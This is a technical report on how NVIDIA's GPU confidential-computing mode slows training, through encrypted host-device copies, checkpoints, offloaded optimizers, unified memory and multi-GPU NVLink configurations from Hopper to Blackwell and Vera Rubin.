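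In Verma and Drean's figures, copies using pageable memory keep 78% of their speed in CC mode. A program that previously used pinned memory loses more. Its copy speed drops from 55.7 GB/s to at most 15.0 GB/s, so its copies take at least 3.7 times as long.

### An image batch and a text batch

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs for image recognition. Training programs usually crop each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. In FP32, a batch of 1,024 images takes up

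1,024 × 3 × 224 × 224 × 4 bytes = 617 MB

One million text tokens, stored as eight-byte integers, take up 8 MB. Dividing these sizes by the measured speeds gives the following copying times.

| Copy speed | 1,024 images | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 55.5 GB/s (no CC mode) | 11 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 3.03 GB/s (slower H100 result) | 203 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 5.83 GB/s (faster H100 result) | 106 ms | 1.4 ms |
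| 10 GB/s (H200 or B200) | 62 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 15 GB/s (B300, pageable) | 41 ms | 0.5 ms |

For text, even the slowest copy adds negligible time. Full training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 80 seconds for a million tokens at 600 trillion operations per second. A 2.6 ms copy adds 0.003% to that. For a model a hundred times smaller running at the same speed, it would add 0.3%.

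The number of copies can still matter when text batches are very short. Yin and Wang profiled an inference server that created several small arrays on the GPU at every step and copied data into them. These calls averaged 1,389 microseconds in CC mode and 31.7 without it, while copies into existing arrays took 31.0 and 25.1 microseconds. A fine-tuning program that sends tokens, labels and a mask in three separate copies could lose about 4 ms per step if each copy took as long as the server's calls, which would be noticeable in a 50 ms step. The server's figure is probably too high for training, though. Much of the 1,389 microseconds may have been waiting time, since reusing the buffers did not make the server faster but a change in scheduling did.

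Slower copies affect training on images more. In *Fastrack*, Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024) measured 35.84 ms per training step for ResNet-50 with batches of 64 on an H100 without CC mode. At that rate, 1,024 images take 573 ms. If the GPU waits for each batch to arrive, the slower H100 copy adds 192 ms, or about a third. At 10 GB/s, the increase is 9%.

If the program copies the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, the test is whether copying can keep up:

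required bandwidth = bytes per example × examples per second

NVIDIA gives the same criterion for inference with large inputs. At this speed, ResNet-50 processes about 1,790 images per second and needs 1.1 GB/s, which is below even the slowest H100 result. The small image networks in Yang and colleagues' training tests needed at most 0.17 GB/s. But at 3.03 GB/s, no network can receive more than about 5,000 FP32 ImageNet images per second, however well the program overlaps data transfer with computation, so a small network that could process them faster would have to wait for data.

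Training is therefore most at risk of slowing down when inputs are large and the model does little computation on them. This is often the case for graph networks, recommenders, and small networks trained on uncompressed video or medical scans. Large models trained on images and text are less at risk because they do far more computation per image.

### Fastrack

Fastrack is an early attempt to measure and reduce this slowdown. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, GraphSAGE and a two-tower recommender. GraphSAGE is a graph neural network, which they trained to classify products using data about each product and its neighbours in the graph. The recommender has one network for users and one for films, and compares their outputs. GraphSAGE and the recommender used batches of 1,024.

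| Model | Transfer without CC mode | Transfer with encryption | Training step without CC mode | Training step with encryption | Step-time increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 ms | 3.96 ms | 35.84 ms | 39.49 ms | 10% |
| GraphSAGE | 2.1 ms | 32.6 ms | 8.66 ms | 39.16 ms | 352% |
| Two-tower recommender | 2.19 ms | 51.43 ms | 35.55 ms | 84.96 ms | 139% |

The last column is calculated from the step times and differs from the paper's headline training slowdown of 10% to 455%. GraphSAGE's step time rose from 8.66 to 39.16 ms, which is 4.5 times as long, or a 352% increase. The paper appears to report that ratio as a 455% increase, while its 10% figure is an actual increase. Its 238.9% overhead for the recommender has the same problem.

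The columns with encryption measure Wang and colleagues' own version of the protocol, not NVIDIA's CC mode. They wrote it with OpenSSL on the CPU and custom kernels on an H100 because NVIDIA has not published all the details of its implementation. In their version, checking the authentication tags on the GPU takes between 29% and 43% of the transfer time. In NVIDIA's CC mode, dedicated hardware in the H100's copy engine handles incoming data, so this part could be much faster.

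The step times also don't account for overlap between data transfer and computation. For ResNet-50 and GraphSAGE, each is exactly the original step time plus the extra transfer time. A program that prepares the next batch during training would slow down less, but the sums also leave out slower kernel launches, which would increase the slowdown.

The ResNet-50 test probably sent data smaller than FP32 images, such as compressed images, so 10% may be too low for FP32 images. Sixty-four FP32 images come to 38.5 MB, and moving them in 0.31 ms would require about 123 GB/s, more than twice the speed that anyone measured without CC mode.

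Encryption on the CPU took 12.98 ms per GraphSAGE batch, which would make each step 150% longer than without CC mode even if the GPU side added no time. The same calculation gives increases of 62% for the recommender and 7% for ResNet-50.

Fastrack has three remedies, each with its own assumptions.

1. **Direct encryption for the GPU.** The data owner encrypts the dataset with a key that the GPU also holds. The CPU then puts the encrypted examples straight into the bounce buffer instead of decrypting and re-encrypting them. This assumes that the CPU never needs to read the examples, so cropping and other preparation must move to the GPU. It also assumes that an example can keep the same encryption each time the program uses it. An operator could then recognize a repeated example, which NVIDIA's protocol prevents.
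2. **Several authentication tags per example.** The sender splits each example into as many as 16 pieces and gives each piece its own tag and a number that fixes its order. The GPU can check the pieces in parallel, which made this work 5 to 15 times faster and increased the data by about 0.5%. The remedy assumes that checking tags on the GPU is a bottleneck. That was true of the custom kernels but may not be true of NVIDIA's hardware.
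3. **Overlapping decryption with transfer.** Most of the work of AES decryption depends only on the key and a counter, so the GPU can do it before the data arrives. The GPU also starts training on a batch before it has checked the tags, and checks them while the next batch is on its way. This assumes that the program can hold back its gradients and discard them if a check fails.

With all three, GraphSAGE training took 24.2% longer than without CC mode, and ResNet-50 training took no longer. Wang and colleagues report a 2.7% slowdown for the recommender, but their reported reduction in running time implies about 6%. They also ran the three models in NVIDIA's real CC mode, and Fastrack was faster for each one.

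However, customers cannot simply install Fastrack, because it replaces parts of the protocol between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. Yang and colleagues are unsure how to build such techniques into NVIDIA's system.

### What a user can do now

Prefetching means copying the next batch while the GPU trains on the current one. A step then takes roughly as long as the slower of computation and copying, instead of the sum of the two. For ResNet-50 with a batch of 1,024 images and the slowest H100 copy, this would reduce the step from about 776 ms to 573 ms. Prefetching requires enough GPU memory for a second batch.

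Existing prefetching code may not work as intended in CC mode. PyTorch's data loader can prepare batches in background processes, but the batches usually stay in CPU memory until the main program copies them to the GPU. Programmers mark this copy as non-blocking, but Yin and Wang found that in CC mode it still blocks the calling thread until the transfer finishes, just as reading the loss back to the CPU can. Tan and colleagues saw the same effect on an H100, where a call to copy 32 MB returned after 1.4 microseconds without CC mode and after 5.3 milliseconds with it. A 617 MB batch would block the main thread for 100 to 200 milliseconds on an H100, and the GPU could run out of work meanwhile.

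A separate thread for copying should avoid most of this delay. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but a thread waiting for a CUDA call in PyTorch lets the others continue. Yin and Wang used this method for copies back to the CPU in an inference server on an H200, and throughput in CC mode rose by 6–7%. They did not test it in training.

The overlap between data copies and computation will probably remain imperfect. Yang and colleagues tried to overlap copies of 512 MB and 1 GB with artificial kernels and found this harder in CC mode, especially when the kernels were short. Adding streams helped only to a limited extent.

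Sending fewer bytes helps whether or not the program prefetches. Photographs normally start with one byte per colour value, so a program can send them in that form and convert them to FP32 or FP16 on the GPU. It can also send the original JPEG files, which average 112 KiB in ImageNet according to Wang and colleagues, and decode them on the GPU.

| Form of 1,024 images | Size | Copy at 3.03 GB/s | Copy at 10 GB/s |
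|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 617 MB | 203 ms | 62 ms |
| FP16 | 308 MB | 102 ms | 31 ms |
| One byte per value | 154 MB | 51 ms | 15 ms |
| JPEG files | 117 MB | 39 ms | 12 ms |

Most of the saving comes from switching to one byte per value, which needs only a small change to the program. Sending JPEG files saves little more, but decoding them on the GPU also takes work off the CPU. NVIDIA developed its Data Loading Library (DALI) to do this after finding that JPEG decoding on the CPU could leave GPUs short of data. DALI can also crop images on the GPU and augment them, or vary them at random, to make training more robust. These steps add kernel launches, so they help most with large batches. Customers should also check that the decoder works in CC mode, since NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper list sample programs for video or pinned memory that do not run.

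A small dataset can stay in GPU memory for the whole run. CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images take 154 MB at one byte per value. The product graph in the GraphSAGE test has about 2.4 million products with 100 numbers each, or roughly 1 GB in FP32. Copying those numbers to the GPU once would avoid most of the traffic that made GraphSAGE the worst case in Fastrack.

Trying pageable memory in PyTorch only requires leaving the data loader's pinning option off, which is the default. The B300 results suggest that copies could become noticeably faster, but the H100 results suggest no difference. Custom code may need a larger change, because CC mode does not allow the CUDA function that pins memory a program has already allocated.

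If copying still limits training speed, several CUDA contexts can share the copying. Yin and Wang needed 5.2 seconds to create eight contexts, which is negligible in a long training run. But the training program would need a custom loader to divide each batch among the contexts and reassemble it on the GPU.

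## What do checkpoints, offloaded state and paged memory cost?

Direct measurements of these overheads are scarce. For training with state in CPU memory, the main evidence is one experiment on an H100 and one simulation of different hardware. The measurements of unified memory come from general benchmark programs. The times for checkpoints and offloaded optimizers are calculated from measured copy speeds. They suggest that occasional checkpoints add little time, while offloading can make a step several times longer if the batch is small.

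### Saving a checkpoint

A program needs more than the weights to resume training exactly where it stopped. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, count 16 bytes per weight for Adam with mixed precision:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
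- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for the two running averages

A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, because the next step computes new ones. The checkpoint then takes 14 bytes per weight, or 980 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. Eight B200s can hold this model during training. Its state, including gradients, takes 140 GB of the 183 GB usable on each GPU, which leaves 43 GB for activations.

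Each GPU copies its share of the checkpoint through the bounce buffer into the confidential VM's private memory. The customer's software then encrypts the data for storage with a key the provider does not have. Finally, the Linux kernel passes the encrypted data through its own bounce buffer to the provider's disk.

The copy speed determines how long the first part of this route takes. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.7 GB/s from a B200 to the CPU in CC mode, and eight GPUs should be able to copy in parallel because each has its own encrypted session. If each GPU copies its 122.5 GB at about 10 GB/s, the copy takes about 12 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds at 50 GB/s. The table gives the share of run time spent on the copy if training pauses for it.

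| Calculated cost | 50 GB/s per GPU (no CC mode) | 10 GB/s per GPU (CC mode) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause per checkpoint | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Share of run time, one checkpoint every five minutes | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Share of run time, one checkpoint an hour | 0.07% | 0.34% |

The result depends heavily on the copy speed. At 3.5 GB/s, the lower of the two speeds that Asad and Grunseid give for copies to a B200, the pause would be 35 seconds. Checkpoints every five minutes would then take up 12% of the run. The calculation also assumes that eight GPUs copying at once don't slow one another down.

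A customer can offset part of the cost by saving less often. Let C be the pause per checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints and M the average time between failures. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

C/T + T/(2M)

The total loss is smallest when the checkpoint interval is T = √(2CM). With one failure a day, the best interval is 11 minutes without CC mode and 24 minutes with it, and the total loss rises from 0.75% to 1.7%. CC mode therefore adds about 1% to the run time if the customer adjusts the interval, and about 3% if the program keeps saving every five minutes.

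Saving less data also helps. The two-byte weights are rounded from the four-byte copies, so a program can leave them out and recreate them later, which cuts the checkpoint to 840 GB. A checkpoint with only the two-byte weights is 140 GB and takes less than two seconds to copy, but training can't resume from it exactly because it lacks the optimizer state.

Writing to disk can take much longer than copying from the GPUs. Writing 980 GB to storage that accepts 10 GB/s in total takes 98 seconds, with or without CC mode. Encrypting that data for the disk would take 70 seconds on one CPU core or 9 seconds on eight, at the 13.9 GB/s per core that Asad and Grunseid measured for AES-GCM. Asad and Grunseid traced disk traffic through the kernel's bounce buffer but did not time it, so how much CC mode slows the disk itself is unknown.

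LoRA removes nearly all of this checkpointing overhead. The original weights never change, so the program saves only the added matrices and their optimizer state. With r = 16, LoRA on all the large matrices of a 70-billion-parameter model trains roughly 200 million weights. At 14 bytes per weight, the checkpoint is 2.8 GB, which a single GPU can copy in 0.3 seconds at 10 GB/s. Copying a checkpoint every five minutes takes 0.1% of the run.

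### Asynchronous checkpoints

Large training runs usually pause only to copy the state into CPU memory, and a background thread writes it to disk after training resumes. The pause is then the 12 seconds calculated above, if the confidential VM has nearly a terabyte of free memory for the copy.

Some programs also try to save time by copying the weights and optimizer state from the GPU while it works on the next batch. They can do this because neither changes during the forward and backward passes. The overlap only works if the copy request returns at once, leaving the CPU free to launch kernels.

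In CC mode the request can block instead, because Tan and colleagues found that the CPU decrypts incoming data during the copy call by default. If the thread that launches kernels makes this call, training pauses as it would for a synchronous checkpoint, even though the program's code requests an asynchronous one.

Copying on a separate thread should prevent this, as it does in inference. In a test on a single B200, Asad and Grunseid moved the copy of each new token to a worker thread, and the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as without CC mode. Those copies were tiny, however, and nobody appears to have published the same test with checkpoints.

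A worker thread also can't make the copy faster. Suppose the forward and backward passes take five seconds. Without CC mode, a 2.5-second copy finishes before the optimizer changes the weights, but with CC mode the copy still has about seven seconds left, so the optimizer must wait. The program could avoid the wait by first duplicating the state within GPU memory, but the B200s in this example have no room for another 122.5 GB each. The next batch may also queue behind checkpoint data, since all of a GPU's copies share one encrypted session.

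### Keeping the optimizer in CPU memory

An offloaded optimizer uses the PCIe link at every step, while checkpoints cross it only occasionally. Ren and colleagues designed ZeRO-Offload, now part of the open-source PyTorch training library DeepSpeed, for models whose training state does not fit in GPU memory. They used it to train a 13-billion-parameter model on one V100, an older NVIDIA GPU on which PyTorch alone ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters.

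ZeRO-Offload keeps the two-byte weights on the GPU, along with the forward and backward passes. The precise weights, the running averages and the optimizer's arithmetic move to the CPU. Ren and colleagues chose this division because the optimizer does a fixed amount of work per weight, however large the batch is. The forward and backward passes do work for every token, which would overwhelm a CPU. Each step then runs as follows:

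1. The GPU computes the gradients and sends them to CPU memory.
2. The CPU updates the precise weights and running averages.
3. The CPU sends new two-byte weights back to the GPU.

A model with 7 billion parameters, for example, has a full training state of 112 GB, too much for an H100 with 80 GB. With ZeRO-Offload, 14 GB of gradients leave the GPU and 14 GB of weights return at every step. Dividing these amounts by the copy speeds from different machines gives the following times.

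| Copy speed | Gradients to the CPU | Weights to the GPU | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 GB/s (no CC mode) | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s |
| 10 GB/s (H200 or B200) | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 2.8 s |
| 5.83 GB/s (faster H100 result) | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |
| 3.03 GB/s (slower H100 result) | 4.6 s | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

The number of these bytes depends on the size of the model and not on the batch, so a larger batch spreads the copying time over more tokens. The next table assumes an H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second and copies at 5.83 GB/s in CC mode. It also assumes that copying and arithmetic don't overlap.

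| Tokens per step | Arithmetic on the GPU | Step without CC mode | Step in CC mode | Step-time increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.9 s | 1.4 s | 5.7 s | 310% |
| 65,536 | 6.9 s | 7.4 s | 11.7 s | 58% |
| 262,144 | 27.5 s | 28.0 s | 32.3 s | 15% |

The CPU's optimizer work would lengthen both steps and lower these percentages somewhat. The largest batch would need gradient accumulation on one GPU. Accumulation reduces copying only if the program sums the gradients in GPU memory, which takes another 14 GB, and sends the total to the CPU once.

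ZeRO-Offload can also send gradients during the backward pass, and it can let the GPU start the next step with slightly old weights while the CPU finishes the update. Blocking copies could prevent the first kind of overlap, just as they could for asynchronous checkpoints. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes another feature, which joins all the weights into one long block of CPU memory to speed up the optimizer. This could also help in CC mode if the program copies the block in large pieces, because small copies run far below full speed.

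Using more GPUs reduces the copying time. Ren and colleagues assign each GPU a different part of the optimizer state, so the total traffic to and from the CPU stays the same regardless of the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs, each one transfers 1.75 GB in each direction instead of 14 GB. At 10 GB/s that takes 0.35 seconds per step, although the GPUs then have to pass the updated weights to one another. But eight 80 GB GPUs can also hold all 112 GB of state between them, in which case the customer doesn't need to offload it.

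### How PipeLLM hides the encryption

Tan and colleagues tested offloading on real hardware, but they offloaded the model's fixed weights, not the optimizer. In their single-GPU LoRA runs, each of which made one pass through about 6,000 conversations, CC mode cut throughput by 36.2% for OPT-30B and 14.0% for OPT-13B. The weights take about 60 GB for OPT-30B and 26 GB for OPT-13B, so the larger model left less free space on the GPU and needed more weights fetched.

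Their remedy, PipeLLM, encrypts weights before the GPU asks for them. Normally the CPU starts encrypting a layer only when the program requests it, and the GPU waits. PipeLLM does the work in four stages:

1. It predicts the next request. Training software fetches layers in a regular order, so past requests show which layer comes next.
2. It encrypts that layer in advance on spare CPU threads, using the message count that it expects both ends to have reached by then. The result stays in the private memory of the confidential VM.
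3. It checks the prediction when the real request arrives. PipeLLM marks the original data as read-only, so any attempt to change it triggers an alert, and the outdated encrypted copy never reaches the GPU.
4. It repairs small errors. If the expected count is too high, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages until the real count catches up. If the count is too low, it has to encrypt the data again.

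This design also lets PipeLLM get around the limit of one encrypting core per GPU. PipeLLM intercepts the driver's calls to the encryption library and encrypts the data elsewhere, on as many threads as it needs.

With PipeLLM, the throughput loss stayed below 19.6% in all of Tan and colleagues' tests, which covered both inference and fine-tuning. For OPT-30B, the step-time increase therefore fell from 57% to less than 25%. The 19.6% limit doesn't show whether PipeLLM helped OPT-13B, which lost only 14.0% without it. Some overhead remained because copies to the GPU reached at most about 40 GB/s in CC mode, even when encryption on the CPU added no delay.

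PipeLLM suits LoRA because the offloaded weights never change. An offloaded optimizer is harder to speed up this way. The CPU rewrites every weight at each step, so PipeLLM could not encrypt a layer until the CPU had updated it. The CPU also needs the gradients as soon as they arrive, so their decryption can't be postponed for long. The 19.6% limit therefore does not apply to ZeRO-Offload. Checkpoints look like a better match for PipeLLM, because nothing needs the data until the disk write, but Tan and colleagues did not test them.

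Tan and colleagues reject sending the same encrypted copy of each fixed layer every time on current GPUs. It would be simpler, but it gives up the protection of fresh encryption. PipeLLM keeps that protection, but its dummy messages may let an operator work out when the program is moving weights. It also depends on the internals of NVIDIA's software, so a customer would have to maintain it through driver updates.

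### A simulation of offloaded training

*TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied the case that PipeLLM leaves out, with the optimizer on the CPU. It simulated ZeRO-Offload for 12 language models with 117 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The accelerator was a neural processing unit (NPU) about as fast as an NVIDIA A100, connected by an older version of PCIe.

The TensorTEE paper compares three systems: one with no protection, one that combines existing designs for secure CPUs and NPUs, and TensorTEE, the paper's own proposal. For GPT2-M, a model with 345 million parameters, the paper reports the share of time each activity took.

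| Activity | No protection | Existing secure designs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the NPU | 65% | 22% |
| Optimizer on the CPU | 23% | 25% |
| Sending weights to the NPU | 9% | 18% |
| Sending gradients to the CPU | 3% | 35% |

Communication rose from 12% to 53% of the step time, and the time it took grew by a larger factor than its share because the whole step became longer. If the NPU's arithmetic takes the same time in both systems, the secure step takes about three times as long, and its communication about 13 times as long.

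Gradients account for most of the increase. Without protection, the NPU sends them during the backward pass, so their transfer adds little time. In the existing secure designs, the NPU must decrypt the gradients from its own memory and re-encrypt them before sending them. This used 84% of the memory bandwidth in the simulation, so the transfer had to wait for the arithmetic.

TensorTEE removes the second round of encryption. The CPU and the NPU share a key and use the same format to protect whole tensors (the large arrays that hold weights and gradients), so an encrypted tensor can go straight from one memory to the other. A small separate channel carries the information needed to check it. Training was 4.0 times as fast on average as with the existing secure designs, and 2.1% slower than without protection.

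These figures are not estimates for NVIDIA's CC mode. Hopper GPUs keep plaintext in their own memory, so they have no stored encrypted tensor to forward or decrypt first. Han and colleagues also modelled a CPU similar to Intel SGX, an older design that stores extra data to check every small block of memory. This made the optimizer up to 3.7 times slower. Intel TDX encrypts memory without the version counters that cause much of the extra memory traffic, and Tan and colleagues cite an average slowdown of only about 4% for confidential VMs. The simulated link also carried four-byte gradients, twice the size Ren and colleagues assume.

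The loss of overlap is more relevant to CC mode. A transfer that normally runs during the backward pass adds its full time to the step if encryption forces the GPU to wait for it. TensorTEE would require new CPUs and accelerators, so it can't speed up an H100 or B200.

### Unified memory and paged optimizers

ZeRO-Offload copies known blocks of data at planned times, whereas with unified memory the driver determines what to move and when. The CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and data moves between them in blocks called pages. When a kernel accesses a page that is in CPU memory, it triggers a page fault, and part of the kernel waits while the driver fetches the page. Yang and colleagues cite a delay of 20 to 50 microseconds per fault without CC mode. The driver reduces the number of delays by handling faults in groups and fetching some pages early.

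In CC mode, every page also has to be encrypted and pass through the bounce buffer. Yang and colleagues call this encrypted paging and measured its effect on standard GPU programs on their H100. Both results are relative to the same kernels run with ordinary copies and without CC mode.

| Memory and mode | Average kernel time relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Unified memory without CC mode | 5.29 times as long |
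| Unified memory in CC mode | 188.87 times as long |

CC mode by itself therefore made kernels with unified memory about 36 times slower. The results ranged from 1.08 times the baseline for one matrix program to 164,030 times for a short image-filtering program. The average must be a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, because the image filter alone would push an ordinary mean of the 28 programs above 5,800 times the baseline.

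These ratios exaggerate the slowdown of a whole program. With unified memory, the kernel's time includes waiting for data to arrive. In the baseline, the program copies the data before the kernel starts, so the kernel's time excludes the copy. A short kernel that reads a lot of data therefore looks extremely slow. A kernel that reuses the same pages many times slows down less, because they can stay in GPU memory after the first fetch.

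Most training avoids the problem, since PyTorch normally puts weights, gradients and activations in ordinary GPU memory. The main exception in fine-tuning is QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the fixed weights in about four bits each. Its optional paged optimizer keeps Adam's running averages in unified memory. When a long example uses up the GPU's memory, the driver moves these averages to CPU memory so the run doesn't crash, then moves them back when the optimizer next needs them.

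Paged optimizers therefore rely on the mechanism that became so slow in Yang and colleagues' tests. Those tests did not include QLoRA or any other training program that uses unified memory, so the factor of 189 does not predict how much QLoRA would slow down. As long as everything fits on the GPU, no pages move and CC mode should add no paging overhead.

When GPU memory runs out, the time needed to move optimizer state depends on how well the driver groups the pages. For the 200 million LoRA weights in the checkpoint example, Adam's two averages take up 1.6 GB. Moving them one way would take roughly 0.16 seconds at 10 GB/s, or 12 seconds at 0.13 GB/s, the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for 4 KB copies.

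Someone fine-tuning with QLoRA in CC mode can use the non-paged optimizer and reduce the batch size or the maximum example length until the run fits in GPU memory. If the run still runs out of memory, it stops with an error, whereas a paged optimizer could slow down a long run without any error message.

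## Which multi-GPU and multi-machine set-ups can train confidentially?

Customers can train confidentially on up to eight GPUs in one machine. Eight B200s can hold the full training state of a model with about 91 billion parameters, though activations lower the practical limit. In its documents, NVIDIA doesn't rule out training across several machines, but CC mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so gradients have to take a slower route through the CPU on each machine. NVIDIA has also announced protection for a whole rack of 72 GPUs, and that hardware began shipping in 2026.

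| Set-up | Software that supports it | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CC mode | CUDA 12.4 (2024) and later | 1 | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe mode | CUDA 12.8 with driver 570 (2025) and later | 8 | Plaintext on NVLink |
| B200, one GPU | Driver 580 (August 2025) | 1 | None |
| B200, several GPUs | Driver 590 | Up to 8 | Encrypted on NVLink |
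| B300, several GPUs | Driver 595 | Up to 8 | Encrypted on NVLink |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | No version found | 72 GPUs in one security domain | Encrypted on NVLink |

### One GPU

NVIDIA made CC mode for a single Hopper GPU generally available with CUDA 12.4. In its August 2025 release notes for driver 580, NVIDIA (2025) still limits this mode to one GPU per confidential VM, on both Hopper and the B200, but calls the limit temporary.

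An attacker who attaches a probe to the PCIe bus or the CPU's memory modules should see only ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against such probes among the goals of CC mode. The attacker could still see when data moves and how much, as well as anything the customer sends unencrypted to a disk or network. The attacker can't read the weights in GPU memory without opening the GPU's package.

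Since driver 580, one machine can run several confidential VMs with a Hopper GPU in each. Eight such VMs could in principle train a model together over a virtual network, but they could not use NVLink, because this mode does not support direct communication between GPUs. Their gradients would take the same slow route as gradients between machines.

Some CUDA features don't work in either single-GPU CC mode or Protected PCIe mode. Apart from GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between GPU and network card, these restrictions matter most for training:

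- Several processes can't share a GPU through CUDA's Multi-Process Service.
- CUDA's compatibility features, which let a program built for one CUDA version run on a driver made for another, are missing. A ready-made training container may therefore need rebuilding.
- Programs that ask a kernel to start before the previous one has finished still run, but without the expected overlap.

### Eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode

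Protected PCIe mode puts eight H100s or H200s and the four NVLink switches between them into one confidential VM. NVIDIA made it generally available with CUDA 12.8 and driver 570, and extended attestation to cover the switches. The CPU must be an AMD Milan or Genoa or an Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs goes through encrypted bounce buffers, as it does with one GPU, but traffic over NVLink is not encrypted. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

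The host's software can't read this traffic, because it controls neither the GPUs nor the switches while the VM is running. Someone with a probe on the NVLink connections could. What they would learn depends on how the customer divides the work:

- With data parallelism, NVLink carries gradients at every step. PyTorch's standard version also copies the full set of weights from one GPU to the others at the start.
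- With sharded parallelism, each GPU collects the weights of every layer during every step. A probe on all the links of one GPU could therefore capture nearly the whole model in a single step.
- With tensor parallelism, NVLink carries activations computed from the training examples.

Gradients can also reveal details of the examples, especially when the batch is small. These links would be hard to tap because they are many fast connections on a densely packed circuit board. Still, Protected PCIe mode is better suited to a customer who distrusts the provider's administrators than to one who fears hardware tampering.

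This mode works only on air-cooled HGX machines, NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU design, and all eight GPUs must be assigned to the same VM. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, is the only communication library it supports. Programs also can't share GPU memory between processes through CUDA's usual mechanism, which rules out some custom communication code. According to NVIDIA's notes, NCCL 2.26.2 can slow applications by up to 10% in this mode, and NVIDIA recommends 2.26.3 or later.

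Protected PCIe mode also limits long runs, because it cannot change its encryption keys while the VM is running. If a message counter runs out, transfers fail and the program crashes. NVIDIA says the starting value for each message is 96 bits long, but the counter presumably uses far fewer of those bits, since a 96-bit counter would outlast any training run, even at a billion messages a second. Restarting the confidential VM fixes the problem, and little work is lost if the run has a recent checkpoint.

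### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The software to support this came later than the GPUs. One customer in the thread found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. NVIDIA replied that a later release would add the feature, and the customer eventually confirmed that encrypted NVLink worked with eight B200s on driver 590.

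By July 2026, NVIDIA listed the HGX B200 and HGX B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption, and it used driver 595.71.05 for its B300 tests. Asad and Grunseid used the same driver version to test eight-GPU Blackwell machines, as did Verma and Drean. In those tests, bandwidth fell only moderately, while small exchanges took several times as long.

An attacker who probes NVLink now sees ciphertext instead of weights, gradients or activations. They can still measure the volume and timing of the traffic, which could reveal how long a training step takes and perhaps the kind of parallelism used.

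Nertney and Mandakolathur describe VMs with "up to eight" Blackwell GPUs, but Confidential Containers, NVIDIA's design for running confidential VMs under the cluster manager Kubernetes, has stricter rules. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that design, version 1.0.0 supports groups of B200s and version 1.1.0 adds the B300. Every GPU in the machine must be in CC mode, and a multi-GPU VM must take all of them, so a provider can't rent four of the B200s in an eight-GPU machine to one customer and the other four to another.

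NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* applies the same rule to single-GPU use. This seems to conflict with the driver 580 notes, which allow several VMs with one Hopper GPU each. The difference may come from the container design rather than the GPUs. Customers who want only part of a machine should ask the provider which rule applies.

### Why Blackwell loses multicast

NVLink switches normally do more than pass data along. With multicast, a switch can copy one GPU's data to all the others, or add up values from all the GPUs and return the sum. This makes an all-reduce cheaper. Suppose eight GPUs each hold gradients of size S. In the usual method without multicast, they pass pieces around a ring and do the additions themselves, and each GPU sends

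2 × (7/8) × S = 1.75 S

With multicast, each GPU sends its gradients to the switch once, then sends out one-eighth of the finished sums:

S + S/8 = 1.125 S

For an 8-billion-parameter model with two-byte gradients, that is 18 GB per GPU instead of 28 GB. The GPU's cores also do less addition, which leaves them free for training.

A switch has to read numbers to add them. In Protected PCIe mode, the switches are inside the trust boundary and the links carry plaintext, so addition can work. On Blackwell, the switches are outside the trust boundary and receive only encrypted data, as Verma and Drean explain, so addition can't work there.

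Adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts from different senders does not produce an encrypted version of the sum, because each sender's keystream is different. The receiver's authentication check would also reject the result. Each pair of GPUs probably has its own key, in which case copying a ciphertext to several GPUs would fail too, because only one receiver could decrypt it.

Blackwell's design protects the customer even from a compromised switch, but the switch can no longer add up data for all-reduces, so they have to go back to sending data between pairs of GPUs. This matters most for tensor parallelism, which needs all-reduces in every layer. It matters little for expert parallelism, where GPUs mostly send different tokens to different places and a switch has nothing to add up.

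Some programs also fail or slow down when multicast is unavailable. Verma and Drean give the example of SGLang, an inference program with a kernel that combined an all-reduce with other work and reserved multicast memory to do so. Without multicast, SGLang fell back to slower separate kernels until NVIDIA replaced the reservation with ordinary shared GPU memory. Training code with similar combined kernels may need the same change.

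Hopper's advantage may not hold in practice. The driver 580 release notes list the CUDA driver calls that create and use multicast memory as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode. NCCL normally uses those calls to set up addition in the switch, so all-reduces on Hopper may also have run without it, at least with that driver. Verma and Drean tested a newer driver but report no test of multicast. They infer from the position of Hopper's switches that it keeps the feature. Customers can check NCCL's start-up log, which records whether multicast is available.

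### Rack-scale protection

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single security domain that includes the connections between its processors. If the design works as described, someone probing the NVLink cables would see only ciphertext. Data leaving the rack for storage or another rack would need separate protection.

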